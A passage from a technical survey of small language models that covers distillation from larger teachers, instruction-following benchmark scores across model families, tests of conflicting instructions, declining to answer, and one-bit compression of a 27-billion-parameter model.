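The same students gained almost nothing in factual knowledge. When asked to compare two algorithms, the best student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues measured factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of short questions about Wikipedia topics. For comparison, they tuned other students on 6,000 similar questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote from ten examples.

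| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad conversations | 10% | 15% |
| Short factual questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. More conversations did not help on this test, on MMLU or on a programming test, while a larger base model did.

The test counts only exact matches, so part of the drop after training on conversations may come from wordier answers, and part of the gain after training on short questions may come from learning to answer in a few words. The 6,000 examples could have covered only a small share of the facts in the test, so the students probably got better at retrieving what they had learned in pretraining. This fits LIMA's hypothesis that tuning adds little knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training a student to state facts it never learned may teach it to guess.

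Results from LaMini-LM suggest that small students guess when they should decline to answer. Wu and colleagues wrote 40 questions that call for declining, such as ones about the far future or an event that never happened. GPT-3.5 Turbo invented an answer to one of them. Its LLaMA-7B student did so 12 times, its 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 student 35 times, and its 124-million-parameter student all 40 times, although all three had trained on the same examples. Alpaca, which has the same base model as the LLaMA-7B student, also failed on all 40, so the tuning data mattered as well as the base model.

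### Explanations and long reasoning

Microsoft responded to this criticism with Orca (2023), a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Its developers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers, often step by step, and tuned Orca on several million of these responses. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna, an earlier model of the same size trained to imitate ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues had argued that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a far larger and more varied dataset. Orca had much more data as well as explanations, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

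Small students do not always learn better from longer explanations. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tuned ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems. One set came from QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length and checks its own work, and another from a model of the same size that writes short solutions. A separate comparison used Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters as teachers. The table shows average scores on five maths tests for some of the students.

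| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, while larger students did better with long ones. The teacher's size made less difference for small students, and only those with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer did better with the small teacher. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points.

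Qwen2.5-3B did better when trained on a mix of long and short solutions than on either kind alone, scoring 45.9 when a fifth of its examples were long. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8. But *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites a later study in which even a small amount of long reasoning made small students much worse, so a developer would have to test the mixture for each student.

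Li and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size, so size does not fully explain the difficulty. They suggest that small models lack the background knowledge to follow long solutions. The words whose probability changed most during tuning were "wait", "but" and others that set the style of reasoning. A student model can therefore learn to imitate a strong reasoner's style without being able to carry out the steps.

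A month before Li and colleagues' paper, however, DeepSeek had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason at length, using solutions by its large reasoning model, R1. It started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics and used far more examples than Li and colleagues did. The resulting model solved about 40% of competition problems in tests reported in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Long reasoning is thus hard to teach to a small general model with a few thousand examples, but a small model can learn it in a narrow field.

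### When distillation beats ordinary pretraining

A teacher can also be too strong when the student learns from its probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues measured this effect in pretraining. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They found that a student's loss follows a formula with this general shape:

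student's loss = teacher's loss + F × (A / parameters^a + B / tokens^b)^c

The parameters and tokens are the student's, and A, B, a, b and c are constants. The teacher's size and training matter only through its loss. F represents how hard the student finds it to match the teacher, and it rises as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. With invented numbers, the effect looks like this:

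| Teacher's loss | Student's distance from teacher | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.10 | 2.70 |
| 2.4 | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| 2.2 | 0.45 | 2.65 |

The middle teacher works best here, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues argue that the gap depends on how well the teacher and student can learn, and that a difference in size is only one possible cause. Their formula predicted the students' losses to within about 1%.

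Whether distillation is worthwhile also depends on its cost:

total compute ≈ training the student + running the teacher on the student's text + training the teacher

By the usual approximation, training a 1-billion-parameter student takes 6 billion operations per token. Running a 7-billion-parameter teacher on the same token takes another 14 billion, so running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. A developer can save the teacher's predictions and reuse them for several students.

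Distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training for the same resources only when the teacher already existed or had some other use. Even then, ordinary training caught up once the student's training passed a certain amount of text or compute. A developer who wants a single small model and has no teacher is therefore better off training the model directly.

Ordinary training catches up with distillation after fewer tokens when the student is smaller. LFM2.5-350M was trained on 28 trillion tokens, more than 50 times the largest amount in this experiment. If the pattern holds that far, matching a teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining would help such a model little. But the experiment measured only loss on web text, so it does not show whether distillation helps a small model follow instructions.

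### Compliance with instructions

Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models (2025) describes distilling the smaller ones in two stages. Alibaba first tuned them on answers written by larger Qwen3 models, then used on-policy distillation, in which a larger model gives feedback on every token of the small model's own answers. Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative to the second stage, typically gives one score to a whole answer. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, note that Alibaba and Thinking Machines Lab have reported similar accuracy from on-policy distillation as from reinforcement learning, with about a tenth of the compute.

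Most of that evidence comes from mathematics and code, but several studies from 2026 measured instruction following. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) compared tuning on a teacher's written answers with two methods in which the student writes its own answers but training uses only the teacher's text, not its probabilities. These are the strict scores on IFEval, which checks requirements such as word counts:

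| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on written answers | 54.6% | 66.9% |
| Earlier on-policy method (GAD) | 54.3% | 68.4% |
| New on-policy method (GRGC) | 56.1% | 71.0% |

On-policy training helped the larger student more, and the earlier method did not help the smaller one. Ordinary tuning on the teacher's answers seems to provide most of the compliance that a small student can learn from text.

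Training a small model on its teacher's probabilities does not always improve it. When Li, Hou and colleagues distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into one with 1.7 billion, the student's score on maths problems rose from 27% to 49%. In a separate run on instruction following, the student's IFEval score did not improve overall and ended at 66.3%, compared with the teacher's 83.9%.

The teacher's predictions did contain useful corrections. Li and colleagues let the teacher replace some of the trained student's tokens where the two models disagreed strongly as the student wrote its answers. About 18 replacements per answer raised the IFEval score to 72.0%, and about 84 raised it to 74.0%. Li and colleagues suspect that training fixed some of the student's choices but made others less stable, because the student became less likely to write tokens that both models preferred.

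Zhao and colleagues found that a teacher close to the student worked better than a larger one. Some of their teachers were copies of the student that had gone through further reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in the student's score and the share of the teacher's lead that it closed:

share closed = (student's final score − its first score) / (teacher's score − student's first score)

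| Student and task | Teacher | Change in points | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, code | copy after reinforcement learning | +7.7 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | Qwen3-14B | +0.8 | 13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | +22.8 | 48% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, maths | copy after reinforcement learning | +12.0 | 71% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, maths | DeepSeek 7B | +2.8 | 16% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, instructions | copy after reinforcement learning | +9.9 | 95% |
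| DeepSeek 1.5B, instructions | DeepSeek 7B | −3.5 | −21% |

Judging teachers by the share of their lead that the student closes can make a larger teacher look worse than it is. The biggest improvement in points came from a teacher more than twice the student's size, although the student closed less than half of that teacher's lead.

The instruction test measured whether models met requirements that a program can check, using three-turn conversations in eight languages. The 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 47.7% and the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher 41.4%. Yet training with the smaller teacher raised the student's score from 31.0% to 40.9%, while training with the larger one lowered it to 27.4%. The student had trained on the opening requests of the same conversations, and each result comes from one run, so the exact figures may not carry over to new requests.

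In maths and code, training with larger teachers stalled early, while the student's predictions were still far from the teacher's. Zhao and colleagues found that the signal that adjusts the parameters had weakened by then, but they did not find out why. Tuning the student on the teacher's written answers first did not fix this in the two maths cases they tried. In the instruction test, the measured difference between the student and the 7-billion-parameter teacher fell from 0.78 to 0.11, but the student still followed instructions less well. Closer agreement with a teacher's word choices therefore does not reliably indicate better instruction following.

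The choice of prompts also matters. In *Beyond Prompt Count*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from a copy that had gone through reinforcement learning in several subjects. With just 48 instruction-following prompts, the student's score on IFBench, another test of instruction following, rose from 30.4% to 42.6%, above the teacher's 40.0%. But its IFEval score fell from 83.7% to 78.4%, and its scores in maths and code fell too. When Wang and colleagues spread the 48 prompts over five subjects, the student reached 36.8% on IFBench and lost less than two points on IFEval. Even compliance therefore involves more than one skill, and a student can improve at one while getting worse at another.

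A developer can limit such losses by using more than one teacher. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a specialist model that became very good at following instructions after reinforcement learning for that skill, but got worse at maths and reasoning. Its developers used the specialist as the teacher for instruction-following prompts only. For all other prompts, the teacher was a frozen copy of the student from before distillation, which limited how much the student changed. The student gained most of the specialist's improvement in instruction following and kept its earlier level in maths and code.

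## What released small models can and cannot do

Anyone can download a released small model and test what it can do, but it is much harder to learn why it can do it. This is because developers usually change the training text, the amount of training, the architecture and the tuning at once from one release to the next, and they rarely publish the trial runs that would separate these effects.

### Instruction-following scores within families

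Developers commonly report two tests of instruction following, IFEval and IFBench. Both use requirements that a program can check, such as IFEval's minimum number of words. IFBench, from 2025, uses different requirements from IFEval, so it can show whether a good IFEval score carries over to less familiar requests.

The table gives both scores for recent models. The Qwen3.5 scores come from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, and are for the mode in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The LFM scores come from Liquid AI's announcements *LFM2.5-350M*, *Introducing LFM2.5* and *Introducing LFM3* (2026). Liquid AI also tested the two larger Gemma models, and eWeek's *Gemma 3 270M* gives the score for the smallest.

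| Model | Parameters | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8B | 44.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | 78.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 89.8% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 91.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 95.0% | 76.5% |
| LFM2-350M | 0.35B | 65.0% | 18.2% |
| LFM2.5-350M | 0.35B | 77.0% | 40.7% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.2B | 86.2% | 47.3% |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6B | 95.4% | 60.5% |
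| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7B | 96.7% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.27B | 51.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B | 63.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B | 90.0% | 44.6% |

Within Qwen3.5 and within LFM2.5, larger models did better on both tests. Across families and generations, size is a poor predictor of scores. LFM3-1.7B scored higher than Qwen3.5-9B, which has more than five times the parameters. LFM2.5-350M has the same size and basic design as LFM2-350M but scored more than twice as high on IFBench. For the newer model, Liquid AI increased pretraining from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens and added large-scale reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed.

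In experiments by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the best IFEval score for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 70.5%. The newer 2-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher, though the two teams tested in different ways.

The same model's score can vary widely between tests on the same benchmark. Qwen reports 59.2% on IFBench for Qwen3.5-4B, while Liquid AI measured 48.4% in *LFM2.5-2.6B* and 38.2% in its LFM3 announcement. Sampling settings, the limit on answer length, or the use of reasoning mode could each produce such a gap. In Liquid AI's comparison, LFM3-1.7B leads Qwen3.5-9B by 24 points on IFBench, but the lead is under nine points if we use Qwen's figure for Qwen3.5-9B. LFM3-1.7B is probably better on this test, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

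Writing out reasoning also helps some small models and harms others. On IFEval, it raised Qwen3.5-2B's score from 61.2% to 78.6% but lowered Qwen3.5-0.8B's from 52.1% to 44.0%. Qwen warns that the 0.8B model is more likely to get stuck in a loop while reasoning and never finish its answer. Liquid AI found a larger drop for the same model, from 59.9% to 32.9%, and had to abandon another test because of such loops. This fits the finding that small student models learn little from long solutions. A model of this size may do better answering directly.

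### Familiar and unfamiliar requirements

IFEval has become too easy to separate the best models, since even LFM3-1.7B scores almost 97%. It also gives little indication of how a model will do on IFBench. In Qwen's tests, three models had the same IFEval score:

| Model | Parameters | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | about 120B | 88.9% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 80B | 88.9% | 61.5% |
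| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 30B | 88.9% | 51.5% |

Small models can also learn to meet one set of requirements without learning to meet others that a program can check just as easily. In Liquid AI's tests, Granite-4.0-H-1B, an IBM model with about 1.5 billion parameters despite its name, scored 80.1% on IFEval and 24.9% on IFBench. LFM2.5-350M, with less than a quarter of the parameters, scored slightly lower on IFEval but almost 16 points higher on IFBench.

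Even a model that scores high on IFBench may not do as well on other requests, because developers can train on requirements similar to the test's. Wang and colleagues raised a small model's score with only 48 prompts. Neither test measures whether an answer's content is good. The safest conclusion from LFM3-1.7B's scores is that a model with under 2 billion parameters can reliably meet many explicit requirements about form, including some that earlier models of its size usually missed.

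### Parameters and training compute

LFM3-1.7B is small in parameters but not in training compute. By the rough formula,

6 × 1.7 billion parameters × 22 trillion tokens ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is more than the 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP of the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA model, the smallest model that improved with instruction tuning in the FLAN experiment. The table compares these models with others. The LFM token counts come from Liquid AI, and the compute figures for the LFM and GPT-3 models are calculated with the formula.

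| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Result after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.3B | 1.3B | 0.3T | 2.3 × 10²¹ | raters preferred it to untuned GPT-3 175B |
| LaMDA, 8B | 8B | 0.15T | 7 × 10²¹ | worse at unfamiliar tasks |
| LFM2-350M | 0.35B | 10T | 2.1 × 10²² | 65% on IFEval |
| LFM2.5-350M | 0.35B | 28T | 5.9 × 10²² | 77% on IFEval |
| LaMDA, 68B | 68B | about 0.3T | 1.3 × 10²³ | better at unfamiliar tasks |
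| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7B | 22T | 2.2 × 10²³ | 97% on IFEval |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.7B | 34T | 5.5 × 10²³ | 95% on IFEval |

LFM3-1.7B follows instructions with a fortieth as many parameters as the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA model, so the FLAN threshold of tens of billions of parameters was not a general requirement. A compute threshold would fit better, since LFM3-1.7B used about 1.7 times as much compute as that LaMDA model.

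GPT-3's 1.3-billion-parameter model used less compute than the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA model, yet raters liked its answers once OpenAI had tuned it into InstructGPT. This is evidence against a strict compute threshold. With suitable tuning, a model could answer customers' requests acceptably without many parameters or much compute. The FLAN threshold applied to a harder test and one particular set of tuning data.

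Parameter count is also a poor guide to how much training a model received. LFM3-1.7B has only about 30% more parameters than the same GPT-3 model, but its training used almost 100 times as much compute.

LFM2.5-350M's training compute, 5.9 × 10²² FLOP, falls between that of the LaMDA model that got worse and that of the one that improved. A compute threshold could lie anywhere in that gap, so LFM2.5-350M does not help to locate it.

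More compute does not always give a better model either. LFM3-1.7B used less than half the compute of LFM2.5-2.6B and still scored 12.5 points higher on IFBench. Liquid AI changed the architecture between the two and trained LFM3-1.7B on more mathematics, code and scientific papers than its LFM2 models. Only 11 of LFM3-1.7B's 24 layers use attention, and five of those are limited to a window of 256 tokens. The other 13 use short convolutions, which combine each token with a few neighbouring ones and run faster on phones and laptops.

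The amount of tuning has grown even faster than pretraining. Liquid AI tuned LFM3-1.7B on 1.75 trillion tokens of conversations, reasoning and other tasks, about 7,000 times as much as FLAN's 246 million tokens and nearly six times as much text as GPT-3 was pretrained on. Reinforcement learning followed. The tuning alone took about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the compute used to pretrain the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA model. A direct test of the old threshold would be to tune a small base model on FLAN's data alone, then test it on types of task left out of the tuning. The base model would need long pretraining with no instruction data.

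### Instructions that conflict with the usual task

IFEval's requirements mostly add something to an ordinary answer. A model can write about ice rinks as usual and also avoid commas. An instruction can instead change what counts as the right response. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested this with Qwen3.5 models of five sizes, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. They gave each model the same questions twice, once with an ordinary instruction and once with a conflicting one:

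- **Multiple-choice questions.** The conflicting instruction asks for an incorrect option. The questions came from a reading test for middle-school pupils and two sets of science questions.
- **Sentiment.** The model must call a positive text negative and a negative text positive. The texts were short informal posts, film reviews and financial news.
- **Arithmetic word problems.** The model must return twice the correct answer. There were three sets of problems.

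For questions with fixed choices, the researchers counted the option or label with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. For arithmetic, they let the model write a reply and extracted the final number. They turned off the reasoning mode, so the models had to answer at once.

Their main measure counts only questions the model can answer in the ordinary way:

failure rate = questions with the correct answer both times / questions with the correct answer under the ordinary instruction

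Suppose a model gets eight of ten reading questions right. When told to choose a wrong option, it still chooses the right one on six of those eight and on one of the two it had missed. Its failure rate is 6/8, or 75%. The two missed questions don't count, because choosing the right option there may be a failure to identify the correct answer rather than a failure to follow the instruction.

This condition matters in practice. When told to reverse the sentiment of informal posts, Qwen3.5-27B gave the true sentiment for 10% of them. This doesn't always mean it ignored the instruction, because it had misjudged almost 10% of the posts under the ordinary instruction, and reversing a wrong judgment produces the right label. With the condition applied, its failure rate was only 2.7%.

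The next table gives results for one dataset of each kind, averaged over three wordings of the instructions.

| Model | Reading, correct | Reading, failure rate | Film reviews, correct | Film reviews, failure rate | MultiArith, correct | MultiArith, failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.2% | 95.7% | 82.5% | 93.6% | 8.7% | 60.7% |
| 2B | 81.1% | 98.0% | 84.6% | 84.1% | 5.9% | 21.5% |
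| 4B | 90.6% | 80.7% | 89.1% | 36.8% | 48.3% | 19.9% |
| 9B | 92.8% | 25.1% | 90.4% | 49.9% | 78.3% | 5.2% |
| 27B | 95.0% | 4.2% | 92.0% | 8.6% | 97.0% | 17.7% |

On the reading and film review tasks, the two smallest models did the ordinary task fairly well, but they almost always did it even when told to do something else. Larger models were much better at following the different instruction, but only modestly better at the ordinary task. Between 0.8 billion and 27 billion parameters, accuracy on film reviews rose by less than 10 points, while the rate of failing to follow the different instruction fell by 85 points.

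Larger models did not always fail less often. On MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems, the failure rate rose from 5.2% at 9 billion parameters to 17.7% at 27 billion, although the larger model was much better at the arithmetic. On film reviews and financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed more often than the 4-billion-parameter one.

Some of these reversals may come from the wording. For the 9-billion-parameter model on financial news, the average failure rate was 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. That spread is possible only if the model followed the instruction almost every time under one wording and mostly failed to follow it under the other two. The medium-sized models were generally the most sensitive to wording, so testing with a single wording could make the same model seem able to follow the instruction or completely unable to.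 The smallest model was more consistent on reading and sentiment because it failed to follow the instruction under nearly every wording.

The arithmetic results are weaker evidence about small models. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 of the MultiArith problems, so its failure rate is based on very few cases. The measure also counts any number other than the original answer as success. If the correct answer is 12 and a model told to double it replies 25, the reply counts as a success. A low failure rate in arithmetic can therefore mean that a model was confused, and the 2-billion-parameter model's 21.5% should not count as evidence that it follows instructions well. The smallest model's 95.7% failure rate on reading is far too high for random choices to explain, since they would give 25% with four options and 50% with two.

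Testing without reasoning may also have put small models at a disadvantage. To choose a wrong option, a model has to work out which one is right and then avoid it, before it writes its first token. Models with fewer layers can perform fewer steps in sequence. Qwen reports 24 layers for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 64 for Qwen3.5-27B. Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measure does not show why a model fails. Repeating the test with reasoning turned on would be a useful follow-up, since reasoning greatly improved the 2-billion-parameter model's IFEval score.

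Even without reasoning, that model scored 61% on IFEval, but it failed the reading test 98% of the time. It often met requirements about form but hardly ever followed an instruction to give up its usual goal. Someone who needs a small model to put answers in capitals can therefore be fairly optimistic, but anyone who needs it to write deliberately wrong quiz options should test that separately.

### The same weakness in other families

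Farajidizaji and Raina tested only one model family, so its training could explain part of the pattern. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, provide related evidence from several other families. They asked models multiple-choice questions and told them to change the correct answer before giving it, for example by writing it backwards, putting it in capitals or adding one to it. A response counted as correct only if it matched the expected output exactly. They compared these scores with the models' scores when asked only for the letter of the correct option.

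| Family | Smaller model | Relative drop | Larger model | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 90.5% | 72B | 37.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1B | 87.6% | 405B | 41.0% |
| Phi-3 | 7B | 74.8% | 14B | 63.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 56.5% | 27B | 45.3% |

In each family, the larger model kept a larger share of its original score, though the drop in percentage points was often similar across sizes. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell 33 points from 36%, and Qwen2.5-72B fell 30 points from 81%. The relative drop is more informative here because the small model then answered almost no questions correctly, while the large one still got about half right.

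Some of these instructions are hard for reasons unrelated to instruction following. For example, a model that reads whole words as single tokens may struggle to print a word backwards. Even GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the tests, lost 36% of its score. The results therefore support the view that small models have trouble combining a familiar task with a change to its answer, but not the view that they keep giving the habitual answer when told to change it. Li, Yan and colleagues' test with reversed labels supports the second view more directly, since models from two other families usually gave the ordinary label when told to reverse it.

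### Knowledge and declining to answer

Small models have also improved on tests of knowledge. In the 2022 survey, no model below 70 billion parameters beat guessing on average across MMLU's 57 subjects. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test, Qwen reports 48.5% for its 0.8-billion-parameter model without written reasoning and 69.2% for the 2-billion-parameter one. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, Google reports 69.4% for Gemma 4 E4B, compared with 67.6% for the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model, which answered without reasoning.

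These multiple-choice tests mix recall with reasoning. Small models do much worse when they have to supply a fact from memory. Liquid AI used the AA-Omniscience test, which counts wrong answers separately from questions a model declines to answer. The proportions below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Parameters | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7B | 7% | 7% | 86% |
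| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6B | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B | 10% | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7B | 16% | 73% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7B | 13% | 41% | 46% |

LFM3-1.7B gave the fewest correct answers but also the fewest invented ones. A small model can evidently learn to recognise many of the questions it cannot answer, even though it can store few facts. The drawback is that LFM3-1.7B answers only about one question in seven.

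A search tool can supply some of the missing facts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, tools raised LFM3-1.7B's score from 7.2% to 13.9%. Qwen3.5-9B scored 16.4% without tools and 17.5% with them. Liquid AI acknowledges that larger models still do better at knowledge and at long programming tasks.

Developers recommend their smallest models for narrow work. Liquid AI advises against using LFM2.5-350M for mathematics, code or creative writing. The model scored 30.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But after a partner company tuned it further, it chose and used software tools correctly over 95% of the time in conversations about smart homes, banking and computer commands. Google likewise designed Gemma 3 270M as a starting point for tuning on a specific task.

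### Compression to about one bit per parameter

A model can also be small in memory while keeping all its parameters. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes two compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up about 54 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Every parameter is −1, 0 or +1 in one version and −1 or +1 in the other. Groups of parameters share a 16-bit number that scales them.

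A choice between two values takes one bit, and a choice between three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. PrismML gives the totals as 1.125 and 1.71 bits per parameter, so the shared scales add 0.125 bits, which works out at one scale for every 128 parameters. The two-valued version then needs

27 billion parameters × 1.125 bits / 8 ≈ 3.8 billion bytes

PrismML lists it at 3.9 gigabytes, which fits on a recent iPhone, and the three-valued version at 5.9 gigabytes. These are PrismML's average scores for five groups of tests, with reasoning turned on:

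| Tests | Original | Three values | Two values | Share kept with two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 96% |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 92% |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 88% |
| Instruction following | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 84% |
| Using tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 83% |

Compression harmed instruction following more than mathematics. PrismML reports that the smallest version keeps 90% of the original's performance overall, but this figure doesn't show the difference. The instruction-following score averages IFEval, which tests familiar requirements, and IFBench, which tests unfamiliar ones, so most of the loss could come from either.

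Compressing a model this much must lose some knowledge if the original stores as many facts as it can. At the estimated limit of 2 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model could store 54 billion bits of facts, but the whole two-valued file contains only about 31 billion bits. The earlier finding that rounding to 8 bits leaves this capacity unchanged therefore cannot hold at one bit.

Someone with about 4 gigabytes available could run either this compressed model or LFM3-1.7B, which takes up 3.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 1 gigabyte at 4 bits. LFM3-1.7B averages 84.8 on IFEval and IFBench, compared with 65.8 for the compressed model, though the two companies may have used different settings. The compressed model can still store far more facts, but it runs more slowly than a model with a sixteenth as many parameters stored at the same precision, and its developers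 first had to train all 27 billion parameters.
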